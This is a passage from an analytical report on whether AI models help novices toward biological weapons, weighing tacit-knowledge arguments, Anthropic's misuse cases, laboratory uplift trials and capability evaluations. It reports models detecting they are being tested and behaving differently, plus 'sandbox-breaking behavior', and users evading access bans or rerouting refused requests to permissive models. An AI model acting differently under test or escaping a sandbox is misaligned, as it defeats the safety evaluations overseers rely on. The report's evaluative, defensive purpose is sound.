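Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of passing each of the five steps, and passing one does not change the chance of passing the next. The chance of passing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If AI raises the chance at two of the steps to 80%, the chance of passing all five rises to 0.8² × 0.5³, or 8%. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has reliable estimates for the real steps.

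The attacker in this example still fails more than nine times out of ten. But AI has made success more than two and a half times as likely, even though three of the steps are as hard as before. The sceptic therefore needs a step that AI does not make easier and that is so hard that almost nobody passes it.

Suppose the chance of completing the hands-on work is only 1%, while the other four steps stay at 50%. The chance of completing all five is then about 0.06%. Even if AI made success at the other four certain, the total would rise only to 1%, but that is still a sixteenfold increase. A very hard step therefore limits how likely an attack can become, but AI can still multiply a small risk.

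Avoiding the hardest step raises an attacker's chance of success more than getting help with the easier ones. If the attacker also has a separate 20% chance of avoiding the hands-on work, for instance by finding a skilled accomplice, the overall chance of success rises from 0.06% to 1.3%.

| Assumption | Chance of passing all five steps |
|---|---|
| 50% at each step | 3% |
| 80% at two steps, 50% at three | 8% |
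| 1% at the hardest step, 50% at the others | 0.06% |
| 1% at the hardest step, certain success at the others | 1% |
| 1% at the hardest step with a separate 20% chance of avoiding it, 50% at the others | 1.3% |
| 90% at every step for half of attackers, 10% for the other half | 30% |

The last row drops the assumption that the steps are independent. The average chance of passing each step is still 50%, but the capable half of the attackers pass all five steps 59% of the time and the other half almost never do, so the overall success rate is about 30%. Multiplying the averages together would give only 3%. Real steps are probably linked in this way to some extent, because a patient and well-organised person is likely to do better at all of them.

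Passing one step can also make another harder to pass. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley observes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that secret weapons programmes usually organise themselves to avoid detection in ways that make it harder for their members to learn. If half of attackers passed each of two steps, a quarter would pass both if the steps were independent, but none would if everyone who passed the first failed the second.

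An attacker might also try again. Ten independent attempts with a 3% chance each would give about a 26% chance of at least one success. But someone who fails for lack of skill will probably fail again for the same reason, unless they learn from the first attempt or a model helps them work out what went wrong.

### The case that hands-on skill stops beginners

Sceptics most often expect the hands-on step to stop an attacker. Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University in the United States, argues from the history of weapons programmes that written instructions always leave out some of what their writers know, because part of it is tacit.

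Her main examples are two weapons that Soviet scientists designed at a Russian institute and then sent to other facilities for production. The staff there received detailed instructions and samples but could not make the weapons without on-site help from the designers. One facility, in Kazakhstan, took five years to achieve production. A team of designers had to work alongside the staff, and adapting the instructions to the local equipment, skills and conditions took three additional years of experiments.

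She gives more examples in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. Another Soviet facility recruited leading civilian experts, who needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from people who had already done it. Former American weapons scientists told her that their programme, which started without such experience, took about two decades to reach the same point.

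Several of the former weapons scientists she interviewed, from both countries, first said that terrorists could easily make such a weapon, but changed their minds after she asked them to describe every stage. They may have been thinking of the stage they knew best and forgetting how quickly the chance of success falls as the number of stages grows. But almost any task looks harder when someone lists everything that could go wrong, and the exercise does not measure how often a determined person would overcome each problem.

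Ouagrham-Gormley also thinks that many writers define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that a model could put into words. Some of it is personal skill that people use without noticing. Some is spread across a team, so that no single member has all of it, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. She argues that repeating past work requires all of these. She adds that a beginner could not tell when a model's advice was wrong. Olvera similarly argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills from mentors, not from text.

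Lalitha Sundaram agrees in a University of Cambridge commentary that people have often overlooked tacit knowledge. She calls the move from computer to laboratory "a significant pinch point" and thinks a model's instructions would probably not be enough. But she asks whether interactive teaching, standardised methods and automation might weaken this barrier.

This is the weak point in the historical argument. The staff in Kazakhstan had documents, which could not answer questions, and they made progress when experts came to watch them work and talk to them. A present-day model can answer questions and comment on a photograph of a failed experiment, so it falls somewhere between a document and a visiting expert. How close it comes to the expert is an empirical question that can't be answered with evidence from Cold War programmes.

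Ouagrham-Gormley has shown that gaps in tacit knowledge badly delayed skilled teams that had good instructions. She also claims that such gaps will continue to stop beginners who have AI, while Sundaram suggests that technology might erode this barrier. The evidence does not establish or rule out either claim.

### What the evidence supported in 2024

In December 2024 Peppin and colleagues reviewed the published research and concluded that popular concerns about AI and biology "are not supported by the available scientific evidence". They headed their conclusion with Carl Sagan's line "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", which puts the burden of proof on those who raise the concerns.

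For language models, Peppin and colleagues relied mainly on four studies in which people used a model to plan an attack on paper. One had no comparison group with only the internet, so it could not measure uplift. Two others, with 45 and 100 participants, found no statistically significant uplift. The fourth, by Anthropic, reported "minor uplift" but did not fully describe its methods. Peppin and colleagues summarised the last three as finding a non-significant increase, although they also listed the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear.

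They also said that the evidence suggested models did not "meaningfully increase the risk" of an attack. Altman and Bland's warning applies here because the studies could support that statement only if they had enough statistical power to detect any uplift that mattered.

Peppin and colleagues' second argument, which did not depend on those studies, was that even if models made planning easier, an attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. If that is right, the hands-on step excludes nearly everyone. However, a model that increased the number by only 10% would add 3,000 people, so the argument holds only if AI has almost no effect on this step.

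They acknowledged that their review covered only public evidence and the models of the time, and wrote that dismissing the possibility of AI-related harm would be "irresponsible". They were right that nobody had publicly shown the mechanism. But they also wrote that current models did not pose an immediate risk, which comes closer to ruling out the mechanism, and the studies were too weak to do that.

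Some of the evidence changed within months. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, described substantial advances since May 2024 in models' performance on tests of expertise relevant to biological weapons. It judged that large-scale risks from near-future models were becoming harder to rule out. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Peppin and colleagues had relied partly on a 2024 OpenAI study, and that by April 2025 OpenAI described its models as close to its high-risk threshold.

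OpenAI reached its later judgment after testing newer models, so that judgment did not show that the earlier one was wrong, although the post calls the change a reversal. These developments make it harder to believe that a lack of information will stop an attacker at the planning step. They provide much less evidence about the hands-on step, which researchers first tested on a large scale in the 2025 laboratory trial.

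### Replies to the argument from skill

Brent and McKelvey (2025) directly challenge the argument from tacit knowledge in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND published at the end of 2025. They argue that safety assessments that rely on this argument may create "a false sense of security". In an earlier version from June 2025, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, they make the stronger claim that such assessments "mistakenly assume" that making biological weapons requires tacit knowledge at all.

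One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011, carrying out complex chemical work without formal expertise. His case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes manage difficult technical tasks. It doesn't show how often, because people study him because he succeeded and know much less about those who tried something similar and gave up. He also worked with chemicals, whereas Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that living material is especially unpredictable.

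Brent and McKelvey also talked with three models from 2024. They report that the models gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus in a laboratory, and conclude that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. If their report is right, the conversations show that a model can put much of the necessary knowledge into words. A beginner might be able to follow those words successfully, but a conversation cannot show that. Ouagrham-Gormley could accept everything the models wrote and still reply that the Soviet staff also had good instructions.

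Peppin and colleagues were therefore writing about models of roughly the same generation as Brent and McKelvey, but they reached the opposite conclusion. Much of the difference comes from where they put the burden of proof. Peppin and colleagues wanted evidence that better information leads to success at the later steps, while Brent and McKelvey wanted evidence that a lack of tacit knowledge would prevent that success. Neither kind of evidence was available, so each side could say the other had not made its case.

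Some proponents claim more than the evidence supports. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, writes that AI tools can help users "substitute for previously tacit knowledge acquired with decades of experience". A model can replace the part of that knowledge that can be put into words, but at most, the evidence does not rule out the claim about decades of experience. Wiblin, introducing an interview on the subject for the 80,000 Hours podcast, says that the reassurance from tacit knowledge was right until recently but is now "crumbling". One of his examples is the use of AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria, but the scientists who built these viruses already had the skills that a beginner lacks.

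In October 2026 SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, published a more precise reply. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. Jia, Bostock, Mak and their co-authors estimate from their own laboratory experience that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. They estimate weeks to months for learning to carry out a documented procedure in the right order and recognise common failures, months to years for learning to adapt a procedure to new equipment or local conditions, and years for learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented.

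Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgment is a barrier, but they argue that the simplest form of misuse requires only basic skills, so a beginner's lack of judgment may not matter. To show how common those skills are, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual engineering biology competition.

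Those figures show that many ordinary people can learn laboratory work. However, most of them learned it from teachers in well-equipped laboratories, which fits Olvera's claim that people need mentors. The estimate of a few weeks without supervision would be better evidence against her, but it comes from the authors' experience rather than a test. Jia and colleagues also leave the question of how AI changes these barriers to a later post.

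Jia and colleagues' estimates are closer to Ouagrham-Gormley's history than the title of their essay suggests. They expect adapting a procedure to local conditions to take months to years, and the facility in Kazakhstan took three years to do it. The main disagreement is whether an attacker would have to do such work. Jia and colleagues give good reason to think that basic skills are learnable. The evidence does not rule out their claim that basic skills are enough, but their essay does not show that the claim is true.

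Outsiders have little chance of settling this, because they cannot check some of the most important claims on either side. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, people with key evidence about attackers' technical bottlenecks keep it confidential to prevent misuse. They have good reason to, since anyone who proved in public that the hands-on step was easy would have to explain how to do it. Second Thoughts adds that the people who understand the risk best rarely write about it publicly, and that advocacy groups, which do, have an incentive to emphasise the worst cases.

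### Anthropic's users

Unlike outside researchers, developers can see how people use their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which people had used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to publish such evidence.

In the first case, Anthropic's automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military institute, aimed to make a virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. In the second, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. In the third, someone used Claude to draft, in about an hour, a whole grant application for research on how certain viruses evade the immune system.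 The last two cases concerned the computational design of toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes.

Everyone involved was a working scientist, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. Their research was dual-use. For example, studying how an animal virus adapts to mammals could give early warning of a dangerous natural strain.

Anthropic shows that the users got around its ban on access from certain countries, and that one asked Claude to keep the descriptions of toxins vague in official progress reports. A scientist in one of those countries has to hide their location to use Claude at all, whether they are working on a vaccine or a weapon, so the likelihood ratio for hiding it is close to 1 and it barely changes the odds of a harmful purpose. The request for vague reports is somewhat more suspicious, though a researcher might also have ordinary reasons for secrecy, such as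 protecting unpublished work.

Anthropic argues that sophisticated attackers would disguise their purpose, and that some researchers might not know the purpose themselves. It cites the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of scientists thought they were doing basic or defensive research. This is a fair reason not to treat an innocent explanation as proof of innocence. But if open hostility and its absence both count as signs of an attacker, no observation could count against the suspicion. The evidence in these cases does not rule out a harmful purpose, but Anthropic has not shown that there was one.

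The cases also provide little evidence about uplift. In the second case, Anthropic's filters had restricted the researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged their help to be "limited" and mostly clerical. Drafting a grant application in an hour probably saves an expert considerable time, but most of the work it describes still has to be done in a laboratory. In the first case, the operators of the platform that served the researchers adapted it to send more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse, so a safeguard on one company's model was not enough to block those requests.

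These users' cases cannot settle the dispute about tacit knowledge, because they all had laboratory training already and at least some had access to specialised laboratories. A lack of basic skill would not have stopped them, although Ouagrham-Gormley's history suggests that even leading civilian scientists would need years to learn weapons work. For trained people like these users, intent may be a more important barrier than skill, and AI might matter mainly by making their work faster.

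Anthropic presents the cases as evidence that scientists linked to "state actors of concern" routinely evade its controls to do dual-use research, not that biological threats developed with Claude's help are imminent. A separate search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic cannot measure uplift from its records alone, because they cover only what the scientists did with Claude, not how far they would have got without it.

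## What trials of AI assistance show, and what their null results exclude

Researchers need a comparison group to measure uplift, and Anthropic's records lacked one. Two of the studies that Peppin and colleagues reviewed, published by RAND and OpenAI in 2024, had one and found no significant uplift. But their participants only planned on paper, so neither study could show whether anyone could have carried out the plans. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit, studied that question in a laboratory.

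### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

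Participants had five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of genetic material in a sample. The middle three formed the core sequence, which stood in for making a virus from its genetic code. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They chose their own materials from a list that included useless ones, and they could try as often as they liked.

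The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main analysis counted the 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, so dropouts could not make either group look better than it was. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. Hong and colleagues say that funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

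The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 participants did so, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group. The success rate with AI was therefore 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

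The planners had expected very different results. They used pilot simulations to choose the size of the trial, and the table shows their assumptions next to the actual results.

| Task | Success without AI | Success with AI | What the planners assumed (without AI, with AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% | – |
| Keeping cells alive | 55% | 69% | 53%, 58% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 58.5%, 85.5% |
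| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 42%, 63% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% | – |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 18.8%, 40.4% |

The planners thought AI would help most with assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty is working out what to do, and least with keeping cells alive, which depends on touch and a practised eye. The results were the reverse. People traditionally learn to keep cells alive from a mentor, yet more than half of the group without AI managed it without a teacher. Olvera's claim that beginners need mentors therefore looks too strong for this skill.

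### Signs of a smaller benefit

The difference in keeping cells alive came close to significance, with a p-value of 5.9%. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, it was significant at 2.5%. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

How much weight this deserves depends partly on whether to correct for multiple tests. Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately, each at the 5% level. If AI made no difference to any of them and the tests were independent, there would be a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. At the resulting threshold of 1.25%, the result for cells would no longer be significant. Hong and colleagues decided against a correction because each task requires a different skill. That choice has some merit in research on hazards, because a correction lowers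 the risk of a false alarm but makes real effects easier to miss.

They also looked at how far people got before stopping. They divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher success rate at 21. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the organisation's own summary, gives 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who reaches the fifth step has already passed the first four. If a few more people in the AI group merely got started, that group could be ahead at every later step as well. In a statistical model that treats progress through a task as a single outcome, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

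It is debatable whether that progress matters. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually, and a real attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks. But in the DNA task, the AI group was ahead at every step except the last, which an attacker would have to complete to have a weapon.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned before the trial. Their model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so the result on one task affects the estimates for the others. It estimates that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the credible interval). The estimate for the core sequence is 1.32, even though slightly fewer people in the AI group completed it, because the model also uses that group's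 better results on the separate tasks. The pooled figures are less trustworthy if keeping cells alive has little to do with assembling DNA.

### What the null result excludes

If the planners' assumptions had been right, about 75 people in each group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But so few people completed the core sequence that the trial had much less power. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result.

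After the trial, Hong and colleagues re-estimated its power using the success rate they had observed without AI. They expressed AI's effect as an odds ratio, the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it. The power was about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3, so the trial had about a 64% chance of missing a true doubling of the odds.

They did not calculate how far the result should change anyone's mind, but the general formula for null results makes this easy. Suppose AI either doubles the odds of success or does nothing. A non-significant result has a probability of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 if AI doubles the odds and about 0.95 if it does nothing, so the odds on a doubling should fall by a factor of 0.95 / 0.64, or about 1.5. If the possible effect is a tripling instead, the factor is 0.95 / 0.27, or about 3.5.

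This calculation uses only the fact that the result was not significant and ignores how many people succeeded in each group. If nine people in the AI group had succeeded, the result would still not have been significant, but it would have raised the odds of a doubling relative to no effect by a factor of 1.8. Only four succeeded, fewer than in the internet group, which is stronger evidence against a benefit than non-significance alone.

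To use the counts themselves, let *p* be the chance of success without AI and *q* the chance with it. The probability of the result, apart from a constant that cancels out, is:

*p*⁵ (1 − *p*)⁷¹ × *q*⁴ (1 − *q*)⁷³

The true value of *p* is unknown, so a fair comparison of two hypotheses gives each one the value of *p* that best fits the observed counts. If AI has no effect, *p* and *q* are equal, and the best fit is 5.9% for both. If AI doubles the odds, the best fit is 4.0% without AI and 7.7% with it. At these values, the observed counts are 2.4 times as probable under no effect as under a doubling. The table gives the same comparison for other odds ratios. The last column starts from an illustrative 30% probability that AI has the effect in question and a 70% probability that it has none.

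| Odds ratio | Success with AI, if 6.6% succeed without it | Odds fall by a factor of | A probability of 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9.6% | 1.5 | 23% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 2.4 | 15% |
| 3 | 17.4% | 6.1 | 7% |
| 5 | 26.0% | 29 | 1.5% |

Someone who began at 30% can exclude a fivefold increase in the odds by a 95% standard. A threefold increase, close to what the planners had assumed, is now unlikely but not quite excluded. A doubling is still plausible, and the trial provides almost no evidence about a 50% increase. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from such a low starting rate, the trial would have needed roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as it had.

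The result looks more reassuring in percentage points. The difference between the groups was −1.4 points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to +6.9). Writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, said a future trial might find an uplift of, for example, 15 points. The 2025 trial makes an uplift of that size very unlikely for the models it tested. If the researchers had chosen a margin of 10 points beforehand, they could have claimed that AI gave no uplift that mattered. But a rise of seven points from a rate of 6.6% would still double the number of people who succeed.

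The more useful scale depends on what someone wants to predict. Making a real weapon would be harder than these three tasks, so the success rate without AI would presumably be far below 6.6%, and AI might be unable to raise it by several points. A ratio is easier to apply to a harder task, though nobody knows whether it would stay the same. People who worry about AI therefore have reason to look at the ratio, which the trial measured poorly.

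These figures apply only to the trial's conditions. Some of those conditions made the work easier than an attacker's would be. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and they did the three core tasks separately, without using the product of one in the next. Other conditions may have held participants back. They could not work on the tasks outside the sessions, they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

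### Bad advice or unskilled hands

People who believe in the tacit knowledge barrier could cite the trial as support. The models did very well on written biology tests, but beginners who used them failed at the bench, so manual skill seemed to be what was missing. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of SecureBio and RAND, challenged this reading in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They went through the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks to see where people had gone wrong.

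They concentrated on assembling DNA. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection and a suitable way of joining them. People can make both choices at a computer, so a good model should be able to help. In the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. That made it look as though 44 people had known what to do but been unable to do it.

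But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the notebooks to see what people had used in their last attempt. Of the 60, 27 had used the wrong pieces, and another four had used the right pieces with a method that could not work. The 12 successes came from the remaining 29, who had a workable plan.

| Of the 60 who requested materials | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
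|---|---|---|
| Failed because of the plan | 4 | 31 |
| Failed with a workable plan | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

Most of the failures thus count as failures of planning rather than of manual skill. There is other evidence that poor advice contributed. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often gave wrong answers about which pieces and materials to use. Joe Torres, who led the trial with Righetti, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The participants seem to have noticed too, since over the eight weeks the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

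Rodriguez and colleagues divide the 12 successes by the 29 people with a workable plan and conclude that the success rate for the hands-on part could be "as high as 41%". This is best treated as an upper figure, because the people who worked out a correct plan were probably more careful or more able than the rest, and so more likely to do well at the bench. If the other 31 had received a correct plan and then succeeded half as often, the rate for all 60 would have been about 31%. If none of them had succeeded, it would have been 20%. However, some of the 29 may have found the right plan only near the end and run out of time. They count as hands-on failures even though they may not have lacked the skill.

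Even on the most generous reading, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. The reanalysis therefore weakens the claim that manual skill was the main obstacle, but manual skill remains a substantial one. The reanalysis also does not establish that the models' mistakes put the AI group at a disadvantage, since the internet group did about equally well without the models' advice. Finding out would require recoding the internet group's notebooks in the same way.

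A rough calculation shows that better advice could have made the result significant, so a mistake in planning could have hidden a real effect. If all 60 people in the AI group had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have assembled the DNA. Only 14 people in that group produced the virus, so at most 14 could have completed the core sequence. A result of 14 against 5 would have been significant. This is the most favourable case, because it requires all 14 to be among the 25.

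Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the 2025 models made, and that they cope better with badly written questions. This is good evidence that one obstacle has become smaller. With the newer models, more people in the trial would probably have had a workable plan.

When a newer model correctly answers questions that an older model got wrong in a trial, that is not evidence that more people would have succeeded with the newer model. A different answer would have led the participant to ask a different next question, and the old transcripts don't contain the rest of that conversation. They also don't show whether a beginner would have trusted the right answer or carried it out properly. Researchers also have to ask the old models the same questions again alongside the new ones. Models do not always answer the same question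 in the same way, so an old model will probably do better on a second try at questions chosen because it got them wrong.

### Beginners at a computer

In the same month as the Active Site paper, another group published a study that seemed to contradict it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared beginners who had AI with beginners who had only the internet on eight sets of biology problems, all of which could be done at a computer. The models came from the same period as those in the laboratory trial, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

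The effect is clearly large, though accuracy remained low. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. The ratio of those rounded figures is 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model rather than simple division.

The study also had few participants for so many problems. Ten people without a scientific background did the multiple-choice and written tasks, switching between AI and no AI from one task to the next. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, did the long computing tasks. Most of them did only one task, and each worked either always with AI or always without it. Some participants had tested language models before, which may have helped them get more out of the AI than the students in the laboratory did.

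For four sets of problems, Zhang and colleagues could also compare the beginners with experts who had no AI. The beginners with AI did better on three of the four. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this result may be weaker evidence about expertise than it appears.

Perhaps the most useful finding is that the models often did better on their own than the people using them. In the Hindustan Times article's figures for a test on faulty virus experiments, experts scored 22% on average and beginners with AI 28%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. Those models are newer than the ones the beginners used, so the comparison is not exact, but beginners evidently fail to get a good deal of what a model could provide.

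### Why both results can be true

The two studies estimate different quantities, so their results can both be right even though their intervals do not overlap. The interval for AI's effect on a typical laboratory task ends at 2.62, and the interval for its effect on accuracy at a computer begins at 2.63. AI could have a large effect on accuracy at a computer and a small effect on laboratory tasks for several reasons.

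One is how much room there was for improvement. More than half of the people without AI kept cells alive, so even if everyone with AI had succeeded, the ratio could not have exceeded 1.8. A fourfold increase is possible only where few people succeed without help, as with Zhang and colleagues' difficult questions.

Where the laboratory tasks left plenty of room for improvement, a single wrong answer could ruin weeks of work. Someone who answers nine out of ten questions correctly gets 90% on a test, but they fail the laboratory task if the tenth question was which pieces of DNA to join. An expert may see at once that a suggestion makes no sense, but a beginner may find out only when the experiment doesn't work.

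The simplest reason is that laboratory work, unlike the computer tasks, requires manual skill. If AI improves people's plans but not their manual skill, it will have a smaller effect on those who already had a good plan but could not carry it out.

These studies put the mechanism in the earlier category "some steps demonstrated". Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that AI helps beginners answer difficult biology questions, and Hong and colleagues have suggestive evidence that it helps them get further in the laboratory. Nobody has shown that it helps them complete the sequence, but the laboratory trial was too small to exclude a moderate effect.

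A third study provides little evidence either way. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of the Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which took about three days. None had worked in a biological laboratory before. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI had no effect, a difference at least this large in its favour would occur about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports a total of three without AI, but its own counts add up to two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare.

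Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that their pilot was too small for firm conclusions. They also argue that trials of this kind should not aim for statistical power at all, because people and circumstances vary too much. They prefer detailed observations of how AI helps or misleads. In an earlier version of their experiment, for example, a model with vision and speech repeatedly output instructions to press red buttons on equipment that had none. The reanalysis of the Active Site trial shows how much such detail can reveal. But detailed observations of a few volunteers cannot exclude an effect, so showing that AI gives no important uplift still requires a trial with enough power.

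### What a repeat could show

Before Active Site announced its results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report that the median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists in the group were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. Forecasters with strong records were the most accurate, with medians of 8% and 16%, but they too expected AI to help more than it did.

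The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by attack or by accident. When 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and 9 raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small change is reasonable because, although the trial is good evidence against the large effect that many had predicted, beginners using AI are only one possible source of such an outbreak.

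No group appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. Cost and time may partly explain this. METR reports that the first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and that developers released four leading models while it was running. Righetti would like to see a trial every six months. He considers the shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, and points out that adding another model to an existing trial is cheap.

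The forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before the reanalysis, which gives some reason to raise them. But even if AI by then doubled the odds of success, so that about 12% completed the sequence, a trial of the same size would again have only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. To be more informative than the first trial, a repeat would need many more participants or enough time for more of them to finish.

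## How AI developers decide when they cannot rule a danger out

Laboratory trials are too slow to guide most releases, because a developer may release several models before one trial ends. Developers therefore rely mainly on quicker proxy tests. They compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. Often the results do not show whether a model has reached the threshold, and the developer has to choose a default.

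### Rule-out and rule-in tests

Testers use a rule-out test to show that a model is below a threshold. They pick an ability that a model would need in order to help an attacker, such as working out why a virus experiment has failed, and set a minimum score that any dangerous model should reach. They then remove the model's safeguards and help it do as well as it can on the test. If it scores below the minimum, it lacks something an attacker would need from it, so the testers can conclude that it is below the threshold. If it reaches the minimum, they know only that it has that ability.

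The engineer could run a rule-out test on the tenant's boiler by checking whether the gas company has cut off the supply. If it has, the boiler cannot be producing carbon monoxide. If the gas is on, he has learned only that he needs to look further.

A rule-in test uses a task so close to the real harm that a model which succeeds could almost certainly help an attacker. Success shows that the model has reached the threshold, but failure shows little, because a model might be dangerous even if it can't manage such a demanding task. In biology, the closest ethical equivalent is a large laboratory trial in which beginners clearly did better with AI at harmless versions of the dangerous work.

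Rule-out tests become less useful as models improve. A test is saturated when nearly every new model scores close to the maximum. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model is above the threshold, and that a model above it would score high 95% of the time. The table shows how likely they should think it is that the model is above the threshold after the test, depending on what share of models below the threshold also score high.

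| Harmless models that score high | Chance of being above the threshold after a low score | Chance after a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 51% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 17% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 10.5% |

A high score is a serious warning when few harmless models score high. If 90% of them do, it raises the probability of danger only from 10% to 10.5%. The testers still cannot exclude the danger to a 95% standard, but the test has given them almost no reason to believe in it. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a critique for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reach the same view of developers' question sets. They consider a poor score a good sign that a model adds little risk, but call a good score "highly ambiguous".

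A low score is reassuring only if attackers need the tested ability and the testers saw the best the model could do. Testers may find the second condition harder to meet as models improve. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's newest models more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic said this made the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the test is less likely to reveal a dangerous ability than its designers think, and they may not know how much less likely.

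### Why Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for severe risks, used to group safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. Until May 2025, every Claude model had level 2 protections, which included training to refuse dangerous requests. Level 3 was for models that could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

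When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it explained that the policy required the higher level not only if a model reached the threshold, but also if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. The burden of proof was therefore on anyone claiming that ordinary safeguards were enough.

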